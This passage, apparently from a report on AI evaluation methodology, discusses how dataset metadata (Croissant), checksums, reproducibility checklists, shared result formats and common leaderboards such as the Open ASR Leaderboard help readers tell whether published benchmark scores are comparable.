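    { "@type": "cr:FileSet",
      "@id": "recordings",
      "containedIn": { "@id": "calls.zip" },
      "includes": "*/*.wav" }
  ],
  "recordSet": [
    { "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
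      "@id": "splits",
      "dataType": "cr:Split",
      "data": [ { "splits/name": "train" },
                { "splits/name": "test" } ] }
  ]
}
```

The dataset is one archive, "calls.zip", and its recordings are all the sound files inside. The last part of the description names the two splits. A full description would also specify how software can find each recording's split, for instance from its folder name.

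The line that begins with "sha256" gives the archive's checksum, a code calculated from the file's contents. A team can use the checksum to verify that they have downloaded the file the description refers to.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends a version number, and strongly recommends checksums for datasets that have a version number, but it requires neither. Makers of "live" datasets, which keep growing, should normally leave the version number unchanged when they add data, and omit checksums for files that they expect to update. Two papers could then correctly cite the same name and version after testing on different data. The specification suggests selecting records by date, which helps other researchers only if the paper reports the date it used.

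Croissant has spread quickly because the large data repositories generate the files automatically. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions in 2024, and MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 in February 2026. These counts measure how many datasets the repositories cover, not how much the dataset creators have documented. In an early test of the format, nine volunteers described ten well-known datasets, and raters found the descriptions readable and complete. All nine volunteers came from Croissant's development community, so outsiders may find the format harder to use.

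### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made the Croissant metadata format compulsory for new datasets in its datasets track in 2025. In 2026 it also began requiring "Responsible AI" fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced this requirement in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* as a way to make datasets more transparent and comparable. The new fields cover limitations, biases, personal information, intended uses, social impact and synthetic data. Two others are more useful for comparing scores because they record which datasets the new one comes from and how its makers collected, filtered and labelled the data.

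The NeurIPS validator, a program that authors can run before submitting, checks that a dataset's Croissant file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant format and includes the Responsible AI fields. It also checks that the records load in reasonable time. The organisers may reject a paper without review if its Croissant file is invalid or reviewers can't get the data. Accepted datasets must be public by the deadline for the final version of the paper.

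These checks can't verify that a description is true or ensure that later papers can identify the test data. The fields required by NeurIPS's hosting guidelines include the dataset's name, licence and files, but not a version number, checksum or split. The requirement also applies only to papers that introduce new data (NeurIPS, 2026), so a team that tests a new recogniser on part of an existing dataset doesn't have to submit a Croissant file for that part, although readers may well compare the recogniser's score with those in other papers.

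NeurIPS reports that most initial submissions in 2025 filled in the basic metadata fields, though 11.9% lacked licence information and 4.9% lacked a description. Very few used the Responsible AI fields, which were still optional. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 69% found the automatic reports on the metadata useful, but 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone.

### A minimal entry that identifies the test data

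Each paper needs a short entry identifying the exact data behind each score, so that readers can tell whether two papers used the same test data. The following invented entry is for a test of how well programs recognise emotion in telephone calls.

| Entry | Example | If the data are private |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | phone-calls 1.2.0 | can stay the same |
| Source | project page, downloaded 3 March 2026, archive checksum 9f2c… | owner and collection dates |
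| Test items | list of 988 recording numbers; checksum of recordings 41d7…; checksum of labels c08e… | the two checksums |
| Counts | training 8,000; validation 1,000; test 988 (412 neutral, 301 angry, 275 happy) | can stay the same |
| Filters | removed 12 test recordings shorter than one second | can stay the same |
| Label mapping | "excited" counts as "happy" | can stay the same |
| Licence and access | free for research, on request | no outside access, with the reason |

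A speech recognition paper would give hours and words instead of emotion classes, and its transcription rules instead of the label mapping.

The team needs separate checksums for the recordings and labels it used, because the archive's checksum can't show which recordings the team removed after downloading the archive or how it merged the labels. For the recordings, the team writes one line per test item with the item's number and the checksum of its sound file, sorts the lines, and calculates a checksum of the whole list. The checksum of the labels comes from a second list, which pairs each item's number with the label used in scoring. Both papers have to use the same procedure, since even a different order of lines would change the result.

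If both checksums match, the two papers used the same recordings and labels. If only the recordings match, the labels differ, perhaps because one team kept "excited" as a separate class. If the recordings don't match either, a reader can use the counts and item lists to look for the differences. If another team tested on all 1,000 recordings, for example, its list would include the 12 extra ones. If both teams had also published item-by-item results, a reader could compare their systems on the 988 recordings they shared, provided the labels agreed.

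A checksum mismatch can also be harmless. Converting the recordings to another file format changes their checksums even if they sound exactly the same, so teams should publish the item list as well as the checksums whenever they can.

An entry like this would have shown that papers using IEMOCAP selected different data and merged classes, and that papers using ACE05 used different versions of it. Researchers may not share the text of ACE05, but they could still publish a checksum, which doesn't reveal the text. Croissant has fields for most of this information. However, a dataset's own Croissant file describes the published version, so a team that filters the data or merges labels would have to write its own file.

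### What readers can learn about private data

Gebru and colleagues suggest that researchers without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to reconstruct it. However, a reconstruction is a poor substitute for the original when comparing scores. A team could record new calls with the same mix of accents and microphones, but those calls could easily be harder or easier than the originals, changing scores by more than the difference between two systems.

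Checksums are more useful, because the owner of a private test set can publish them without releasing the data. If two of a company's reports give the same checksums, it probably used the same test set both times. Checksums would have helped explain why two rivals changed places in Alibaba's dialect tests. Matching checksums for the recordings would have ruled out a change in the audio, and a separate checksum for the transcripts would have shown that the expected answers had changed along with the task.

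Readers would still have to trust that the company ran the test on those files. An outside auditor with access to the files could confirm that they match the checksums, as could anyone else if the company later released them. Owners should avoid publishing a separate checksum for each short transcript, because an outsider could calculate checksums for likely sentences and look for a match. One checksum for the whole list largely prevents this.

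Even a full entry doesn't let readers compare a score on private data with one that another company measured on its own recordings. NeurIPS accepts papers with a private test set but expects the public data to be the main contribution. It suggests also releasing a public test set collected the same way as the private one, which other teams could run their systems on.

### How complete documentation is

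*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. It first appeared in 2023, before Croissant.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| number of items | 90% |
| licence | 79% |
| sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| updates | 38% |
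| recommended splits | 31% |
| permanent identifier (DOI) | 9% |
| what happens to older versions | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues found that most of the information that would identify a test set was missing from the documentation they examined. Some of it may be in the papers that introduced the datasets, which they deliberately excluded from their review. They also recorded only whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

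Recommended splits appeared for 92% of the datasets on Hugging Face but for only 8% to 12% on the other three repositories. Rondina and colleagues found that, in general, information was common where a repository's form had a field for it and almost absent elsewhere. Adding fields for the dataset's version and test items to these forms might therefore achieve more than another set of guidelines.

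*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, each worth up to 15 points. At least two reviewers scored every benchmark and then agreed on a result. The average score was 10.1 for documentation and 6.1 for implementation, which includes access to the data and code. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for repeating their published results, and four had one for only some of the results. Model developers often report MMLU and GPQA together, but MMLU had the lowest overall score, at 5.5, while GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, got 11.0.

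A documentation score of 10.1 seems fairly good, but readers may still be unable to identify the test data, because benchmarks also earn points for a quick-start guide, code comments and peer-reviewed publication, and every criterion has the same weight. Almost none of the 24 benchmarks included standardised metadata. Reuel and colleagues advise developers to mark even small changes, such as removing faulty questions, with a new version, but they didn't score benchmarks on this. Their sample favours well-known benchmarks, and their criteria apply only to public ones.

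*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 critical studies and found that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data were made. One reason is that researchers reuse data. The review cites a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Each reuse may add a new selection or set of labels that the original documentation doesn't cover.

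These studies measured how much documentation exists. None tested whether better documentation leads to fewer invalid comparisons, although the cases of IEMOCAP and ACE05 make that plausible.

### Effort and outdated descriptions

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time and may expose a company to legal risks, for instance by accidentally revealing confidential information. Several teams have tried to reduce the work with software. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) uses language models to extract details such as recommended splits from existing descriptions, though they can't recover a split that nobody wrote down. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates a Croissant file from a folder of data.

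Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because they want the makers of a dataset to think about what they are doing and perhaps change it. Their argument is convincing for questions about consent, bias and suitable uses, but not for counts and checksums. A program calculates these more reliably than a person, and running it takes very little extra time if the test data is already in a folder.

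Documentation can also become outdated when the makers of a dataset correct labels or add recordings. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with every new version, but concede that this doesn't suit data that change constantly. NeurIPS may remove a paper if its dataset changes enough to invalidate the reviews, but only until the proceedings are published. The simplest solution is to freeze a test set under a version number and keep it available after a newer version comes out.

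Makers can't always keep an old version of a dataset, because they may have to delete recordings when a speaker withdraws consent. If a speaker withdraws 20 of 1,000 test recordings, a later team can run its system only on the remaining 980. If the earlier team published a list of its test items and the result for each, anyone can recalculate the older system's score on those 980 and compare the two systems.

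## Checklists and records of how a score was produced

Two teams that can prove they used the same test items may still have used different prompts, numbers of runs or scoring software. Conferences ask authors about these details in checklists, and some newer projects store them in records that software can read.

### What the checklists ask

NeurIPS introduced a compulsory reproducibility checklist in 2019, partly inspired by one that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the NLP Reproducibility Checklist in 2020. Of its 19 items, 11 match items on the NeurIPS list. The ACL's reviewing system later combined reproducibility with ethics in the Responsible NLP Checklist, which has 23 questions.

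| Information | NLP Reproducibility Checklist | Responsible NLP Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| split | details of training, validation and test data | number of examples and splits |
| preprocessing | excluded data and all processing steps | partly covered by the question on software |
| runs | number of runs (at two of four conferences); mean, variance or error bars | whether a result is from a single run, a mean or a maximum |
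| scoring | explanation of metrics, with links to code | packages, versions and settings |
| code | link to the code and what it depends on | no separate question |
| copied scores | no question | no question |

The question about packages and settings covers what most ROUGE papers left out. But neither checklist has a question about which scores in a comparison table come from earlier papers. Authors could truthfully answer yes to every question about their own system and still compare its score with one produced under an unknown protocol.

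Authors don't have to include the information listed on the checklists. On the older checklist, they only had to mark whether their paper contained it. On the newer one, they are also asked to name the relevant section if they answer yes and to give a reason if they answer no.

### What studies of the checklists measured

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists of 10,405 papers submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. When the researchers grouped papers by number of yes answers, it accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). The relationship is probably much weaker for individual papers, because grouping averages out most of their differences. Papers with a yes for every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted, and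 the researchers suspect that some of these authors had simply ticked everything.

At two of the conferences, reviewers also rated how reproducible each paper seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Papers with a link to code scored 0.30 points higher than those without, the largest difference for any item, but their acceptance rate was nearly the same.

These results don't show that the checklist made scores more comparable. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also have more to report, with or without a checklist. The reproducibility ratings are reviewers' impressions, and even a paper that is easy to reproduce can use a different protocol from the papers it is compared with.

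There is some evidence that authors now report more. An earlier study checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand for ten of the items, and eight of the ten were more common in the later checklists. However, the later figures are self-reported. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. In the ACL data, 45.9% claimed to link to code, and Magnusson and colleagues estimate the true share would be about 33% if these authors overstated to the same degree. They also found little change from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

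Even an honest "yes" on a checklist may not tell readers enough. Explaining the metrics was one of the items authors most often said they had covered, but a paper can explain what ROUGE measures without naming the package or its settings.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, did so in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined all 3,214 of them and found many careless answers. Of the 1,809 checklists from the main conference, 281 (15.5%) contained a contradiction, for example a no to whether the authors had used or created any datasets or similar materials, followed by a yes to whether they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match this count.)

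When authors answered no to a question that applied to them, 44.9% of their explanations were blank or had at most ten words. About 10% of all the explanations were blank. Length is a rough measure of quality, since "We ran each model once because of cost" has eight words and tells readers what they need to know. Yes answers can also be hard to check. In one checklist, more than 40 references pointed to fewer than five sections of the paper, so a reader looking for the number of runs would have to search through long passages.

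Neither study tested whether papers that report the same system on the same benchmark disagree less often, or at least explain their disagreements more often, after a conference introduces a checklist. That would be a better test of whether checklists help, and it could compare pairs of papers as the audit of satellite-imagery research did.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) requires every paper in its main track to include the completed checklist, and may reject papers without review if they don't meet its submission requirements. It encourages authors to upload their code but doesn't require it. The code should include both training and evaluation, and if it can't run on its own, authors should explain why.

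The ACL's system also requires an answer to every question, although it accepts "no" and "not applicable". ACL Rolling Review, which handles the submissions, can reject without review any paper that breaks the rules in its call for papers.

A conference can check that authors have filled in a form much more easily than it can check that their answers are true. Reviewers could compare the answers with the paper, but they have limited time. In data from 2021, 77% of ACL reviewers called the checklist somewhat or very useful. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the same of theirs in 2019, though they could also answer that they hadn't read it.

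### Standards for other fields and for company reports

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and political science. The questions include how the researchers selected and processed their data, whether information from the test data could have leaked into training, and how they measured performance and uncertainty. The checklist is mainly meant to prevent false scientific claims, but the answers would also help readers compare two studies.

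STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for the reports that companies release with new AI models. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should describe how they built and scored each test, which version of the model they used, how they tried to get the best performance from it, and how well people did on the same tasks. These details matter when comparing any two models, but STREAM covers only a narrow group of tests.

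The US standards institute, NIST, has drafted broader guidance for testing language models, NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In November, its AI centre asked for comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people accomplish tasks (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

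Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed a joint guide to evaluation in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, by NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to interpret results or test agents, and refers readers to NIST's draft for some of the problems with agents. It can therefore help an institute run a test well, but not decide when two institutes' scores are comparable.

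### A shared format for results

Checklists and guidance leave the details in prose, spread over papers, appendices and footnotes. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common file format for test results and a public database to collect them. Each record covers one evaluation of one model. This is a shortened, invented example for a model that answered 82% of 1,000 questions correctly:

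```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "science-quiz/example-lab_model-b/1772539200",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1772539200",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "lm-eval-harness", "version": "0.4.9" },
  "model_info": { "id": "example-lab/model-b",
                  "inference_engine": "vLLM" },
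  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "science-quiz",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "hf_dataset",
                     "hf_repo": "example/science-quiz" },
    "metric_config": { "score_type": "continuous",
                       "lower_is_better": false },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.82,
                       "uncertainty": { "standard_error": 0.0121 } },
    "generation_config": {
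      "generation_args": { "temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 512 },
      "additional_details": { "num_fewshot": "5" } }
  } ],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl", "file_path": "model-b_samples.jsonl",
    "checksum": "5b7e...", "total_rows": 1000 }
}
```

The source fields show that someone other than the model's developer ran the test, and that the score comes directly from that run, not from a paper or leaderboard. The next fields identify the harness and the software that ran the model. The settings near the end include the maximum length of an answer, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

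The last field points to a second file with one entry per question. Each entry can hold the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the score, and for agents, the full series of messages and tool calls. It can also contain a code calculated from the question and its correct answer. A program can use this code to match questions across two teams' files for a paired test, even if the teams numbered the questions differently.

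Few researchers would fill in such files by hand, so the project provides converters for the logs of three common harnesses, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI. Volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. Conversion can introduce errors. If the converter for lm-eval-harness finds no numerical score for a question, it records a zero and marks the answer wrong, so a researcher who recalculated the total from that file could get a lower score than the original.

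The database accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude most published results. It also keeps conflicting records, including both of the MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B that caused the dispute in 2023, with the circumstances of each. An automatic check looks for missing required fields and values of the wrong type, but it can't verify that the team used the temperature it stated.

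By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models, and most of them lacked important settings. The software or service that ran the model was unknown for about 99% of results. On average across the 31 source formats, 23% of records included the temperature. This average gives a format with a few dozen results the same weight as one with many thousands, so the share of all results with a stated temperature is probably much lower. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents the average as a measure of how often settings were disclosed.

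### What Evaluation Cards add

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and shows readers what information is missing. Its website identifies the exact part of the benchmark and the metric behind a score. In one example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

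Each card has four signals:

- Reproducibility shows whether the record gives the basic settings for repeating the test. These are the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents.
- Completeness is the share of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results that contain information.
- Provenance shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
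- Comparability warns readers when scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5%, and lists the settings that differ.

The comparability threshold is the same for tests of every size. On a competition with 30 problems, two lucky answers are enough to trigger the warning. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a three-point difference would not trigger it, even though a difference that large is far too big to be due to chance.

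Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| combinations without a temperature | 93.9% of 50,461 |
| model–benchmark pairs reported by one party only | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| groups of scores from several organisations that differed by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 |
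| basic settings given by developers, where both kinds of source reported a score | 0.0% on average over 180 pairs |
| basic settings given by third parties for the same pairs | 16.6% on average |

A score with only one source can still be comparable with others. Hugging Face's second leaderboard supplied 27,444 of the results in Every Eval Ever, from running about 4,600 models on the same six benchmarks. Readers can compare these scores with one another because they share a protocol. But if nobody else has tested a model on a benchmark, readers can't tell whether another team would get a similar score.

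About half of the 181 groups disagreed, which is worrying but doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. The groups are a tiny and probably unusual part of the data, since organisations tend to retest prominent models and may be more likely to retest when a score looks suspicious. In the audit of satellite-imagery papers, only 19% of repeated results were at least five points apart.

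The 0.0% for developers almost certainly understates what they disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic described many of their settings in footnotes and system cards in September 2026, and a program that copies scores from a table can easily miss such notes. Third-party results more often come from harness logs, which contain the settings in a form that converters can read, so the gap between 0.0% and 16.6% may partly reflect where the records came from. The cards also list the plan and limits as missing for every agent result, which suggests that the programs couldn't collect this information. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are properties of public reporting and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That may be true of machine-readable reporting, but to find out how much developers disclose, someone would have to read a sample of their reports, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi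 did for twelve benchmark papers.

### Which differences a record can repair

With a good record, readers would have seen at once that the two LLaMA scores came from different harnesses, but they still couldn't have calculated one score from the other.

Whether readers can remove a difference depends on the stage of the test at which it arose and on what the teams have published.

| What differs | What readers need | What they can do |
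|---|---|---|
| scoring rule or text normalisation | both systems' outputs | score them again in the same way |
| selection of test items | results for each item | compare the systems on the items they share |
| unit of the score | the quantities used to calculate it | convert one score |
| prompt, temperature, tools or time limit | access to a model | run it again |

Perplexity is an example of a difference in units. It measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. A program adds up the model's prediction loss over the whole text, divides it by the length and takes the exponential:

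perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ length)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. On the same text, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama-2-7B, although the total loss was identical. A reader who knows that the text has 1.28 tokens per word for this model can convert the first figure into the second by raising it to the power of 1.28. The ratio differs between models. For OPT-6.7B, the two figures were 10.86 and 12.29, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word.

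Item-by-item records can also reveal faults that are not visible in total scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared every answer's score with the official one. On one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. Both used the same procedure to select examples, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the procedure selected different ones. On a reasoning test, the Pythia models' official answers were empty and scored zero, while the same models gave real, mostly wrong answers in the rerun. A reader who saw only the totals might have mistaken either difference for ordinary variation between runs.

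The researchers could recognise these faults but couldn't always identify the cause, because they lacked some details of how the models were served in the official runs.

### Voluntary records and compulsory ones

Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards both rely on voluntary contributions. Reuel and colleagues chose not to assign grades or pass marks, and only show the gaps in reporting. This lets them include results from companies that would never fill in a form. It also gives a company little reason to publish a setting that makes its score look less impressive, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that developers may keep leaving out important details.

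Requirements seem to change what people report. At NeurIPS, authors filled in the compulsory Croissant fields far more often than the optional ones. But the contradictions in the EMNLP checklists show that people can comply without taking much care. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable questions that don't apply and reject blank explanations, which would prevent contradictions but not false answers.

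A conference could get more reliable information by asking authors to upload files that software produces during the test, much as SacreBLEU produces its signatures. The files would include the harness's record and the result for every item, and a program would recalculate the total and compare it with the score in the paper. This would catch copying mistakes and undisclosed changes to the test set, but not a team that ran the test ten times and uploaded the best run.

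Checking reported scores requires repeating at least a few of the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or about 2 cents to $1.60 per result. The estimate assumes that each benchmark has 1,000 short questions with very short answers, so a conference could afford spot checks on ordinary question-answering tests but not on long agent tasks. A cheaper option is to reward authors whose material somebody has checked. The NAACL conference did this in 2022 with a badge for papers whose code was available, and it received links for 24.3% of papers.

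Conferences have no power over the technical reports and announcements in which companies publish many of the most widely read scores, but large buyers could ask for records. NIST's AI centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, evaluate AI systems during purchasing. The GSA could consider only scores that come with a complete record. Regulators could go further, and Batzner and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already calls for reproducible risk assessments. But that requirement wouldn't necessarily cover the comparison tables in a product announcement.

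Any required list of settings also needs regular revision. The basic settings in Evaluation Cards include the temperature but not the effort setting, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. A developer could therefore report every basic setting and still leave out one of the most important. Every Eval Ever numbers each version of its format and can add fields without changing old records, so a conference or buyer could require the current version instead of writing its own fixed list.

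## Running every system on one common test

Readers often can't convert a score from one test into a score on another, even when both tests are fully documented. One solution is for a single organiser, or a single fixed program, to test every system under the same protocol. A team can also do this by rerunning all the rival systems for its own paper, but an outside organiser has less reason to favour one of them.

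DARPA, the US military's research agency, introduced its first speech-to-text benchmark in 1987, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the government evaluations that followed, now called shared tasks, competing teams trained on the same recordings, and the standards institute now known as NIST scored their transcripts of new recordings. The TREC competitions brought the format to search engines in the 1990s, and WMT brought it to translation in 2006. WMT's organisers publish new texts every year, and teams have a few days to submit their translations. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2022), Raji, Bender and colleagues accept that common tasks are useful, but object that researchers came to treat a few datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet, as measures of general ability.

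### A shared dataset for detecting dementia

Many researchers who try to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech have used the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without dementia describe the same drawing of a kitchen. Different teams picked different recordings from it. The two groups differ in size and age, and some people appear more than once, so a program could score well by recognising an elderly voice or a voice from its training data.

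In 2020 Luz, Haider and colleagues organised the ADReSS challenge to give everyone the same data. They selected 156 speakers from the corpus, half of them with dementia, and matched the two halves for age and sex. They also reduced background noise and evened out the volume. The training data had 108 speakers and the test data 48. Half the speakers in each set had dementia, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Teams received the test recordings without the diagnoses and could submit up to five sets of answers.

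The organisers' own simple programs classified 30 of the 48 test speakers correctly (62.5%) from sound alone and 36 (75%) from transcripts. The best team classified 43 correctly (89.6%). Readers can compare these scores directly, unlike most earlier ones, but the scores aren't very precise. Each speaker changes a score by 2.1 percentage points, and a score near 85% has a standard error of about 5 points. Each team also had five attempts, so the result it reports may be high partly by chance.

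Having equal numbers of people with and without dementia makes the test fair but unlike a doctor's practice. Far fewer than half of the people in general screening have dementia, so a larger share of a system's positive results would be false alarms there than in the test.

### How the Open ASR Leaderboard works

ADReSS had a deadline, whereas the Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face runs, keeps accepting new systems. By 27 March 2026 it compared 86 speech recognisers from 26 organisations on 12 datasets, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard*. A new recogniser gets onto it in five steps:

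1. The developer writes a script that runs the recogniser on the leaderboard's datasets, which Hugging Face hosts in a form that is ready to load. The main ranking uses English clips of up to about 30 seconds from audiobooks, meetings, podcasts, talks, parliamentary speeches and financial calls. Separate rankings cover longer English recordings and five other European languages.
2. The developer submits the script and the resulting scores as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the leaderboard's public code.
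3. The organisers run the script on their own computer to check the scores.
4. The leaderboard's program normalises all the transcripts and references in the same way and calculates the WER on each test set.
5. The leaderboard ranks the recognisers by their average WER.

Developers had added 56 models this way by March. The average gives every test set equal weight, so 5 hours of speeches from the European Parliament count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

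The organisers also measure speed, which they define as the length of the audio divided by the time needed to transcribe it. At a speed of 100, an hour of speech takes 36 seconds. They run all the open models on the same type of graphics processor, so the speeds are comparable.

The paper's main table lists 19 open models, and the order changes a great deal when speed counts. These are six of them:

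| Model | WER | Place by WER | Speed | Place by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 1 | 525 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 3 | 418 | 7 |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 4 (tied) | 145 | 16 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 8 | 3,390 | 2 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 16 | 146 | 15 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96% | 19 | 6,400 | 1 |

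The fastest of the 19 models is also the least accurate. Parakeet's error rate is 0.63 points higher than Cohere's model's, but it is more than six times as fast, so someone with thousands of hours of recordings may well prefer it. Sixteen of the models are both slower and less accurate than another model in the table, though they may have other advantages, such as covering more languages. The three exceptions are Cohere's model, this version of Parakeet and FastConformer. The table has no speeds for commercial services, which run on their owners' computers.

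Results also depend on the length of the recordings. Cohere's model has a lower error rate than ElevenLabs' commercial Scribe v2 on short clips (5.42% against 5.83%), but a higher one on long recordings (9.73% against 7.32%). Canary Qwen's speed drops from 418 on short clips to 16 on long recordings.

Scores from the same leaderboard can also stop being comparable when the organisers change the test. In November 2025, a post titled *Open ASR Leaderboard* reported an average WER on long recordings of 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 and 6.68% for NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B. In the March 2026 paper, their scores were 11.2% and 12.9%. The models' speeds were the same in both, and the leaderboard had grown from 11 to 12 datasets, so a hard new dataset probably explains most of the rise. A paper that compared Whisper's November score with the March score of Cohere's model, 9.73%, would put Whisper ahead,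 although Cohere's model beat it in the March table. Anyone who cites a leaderboard score should therefore give its date.

### How much a common test fixes

The Open ASR Leaderboard leaves training to the developers and ranks finished speech recognisers. SUPERB, a benchmark from 2021, instead compares models such as HuBERT that learn general features of speech. Researchers leave each model unchanged and follow fixed recipes to train a small program on top of it for each of several tasks. Because the training for each task is the same for every model, the scores mainly reflect the quality of the models' features and don't show which finished product is best.

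*SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the conditions under which a model runs. The same model can give different answers depending on the software, hardware, numerical precision and retry settings. The system records all of these before a test begins, along with the version of every scoring program. An AI agent installs each new model and gets it working, but can't write its own scoring rules. If anything that affects the score changes, the system treats the result as a new test.

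In a trial with 18 speech models, OpenAI's Codex agent got 12 working on its first attempt, and all 18 when it had SURE-EVAL's guidance and checks. The trial doesn't show how reliably the agent could repeat this. If it can do so reliably, the work of getting a rival's system to run should become a much less important reason for copying scores. It is now one of the main ones.

Identical settings can still put some models at a disadvantage. SURE-EVAL turns off retries where it can, but Whisper's standard software uses them to recover from bad transcripts. SURE-EVAL's scores for Whisper may therefore understate the accuracy that users get.

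### Hidden test sets and the leaderboard's private track

Anyone can download the leaderboard's public test data, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A hidden test set, which the organiser keeps secret but uses to score every system, is a compromise between secrecy and comparability. ADReSS, a challenge to detect Alzheimer's dementia from speech, released its test recordings and hid only the diagnoses. Organisers can hide the recordings as well if developers submit their programs for the organisers to run.

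Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes a track of this kind, which the company added in May 2026. ("Benchmaxxing" means tuning a model to do well on a benchmark without making it more useful.) Appen and DataoceanAI, two companies that sell speech data, supplied the private recordings, about 30 hours of English in 11 sets. They include scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit their models as before, and the organisers check the public results and then run the models on the private recordings.

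A separate page shows how each recogniser's error rates differ between scripted and conversational speech, and between American and other accents. It also gives an overall average, in which Appen's 10 hours count as much as DataoceanAI's 20. Hugging Face doesn't publish scores for the individual sets, because developers could use them to tune a model to one supplier or accent.

The leaderboard's default average still uses only the public sets. Users can include the private ones, and a column then shows how many places each recogniser moves in the ranking. A large drop might mean that a developer tuned the recogniser to the public tests, but it might also mean that the recogniser is worse at Indian accents or casual conversation. *Excess Separability* proposed holding back a random part of the same recordings, and testing on that part would distinguish these explanations better.

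Hugging Face leaves the private sets out of the default average because the suppliers also sell training data to companies that build speech recognisers. It asked both suppliers not to give these recordings to their clients, but acknowledges that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a client's model. Using two suppliers reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Wei Chu urged caution for the same reason, and complained that good free datasets get overlooked because their makers have no sales teams.

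As with in-house test sets, outsiders can't check the private set's transcripts or run a paired test on it. They also can't find out which developers have bought similar data. To test a commercial service, the organisers have to send it the recordings, so its owner could in principle keep them. The recordings are safest when the organisers run the model on their own computer.

### Who runs the test and who enters it

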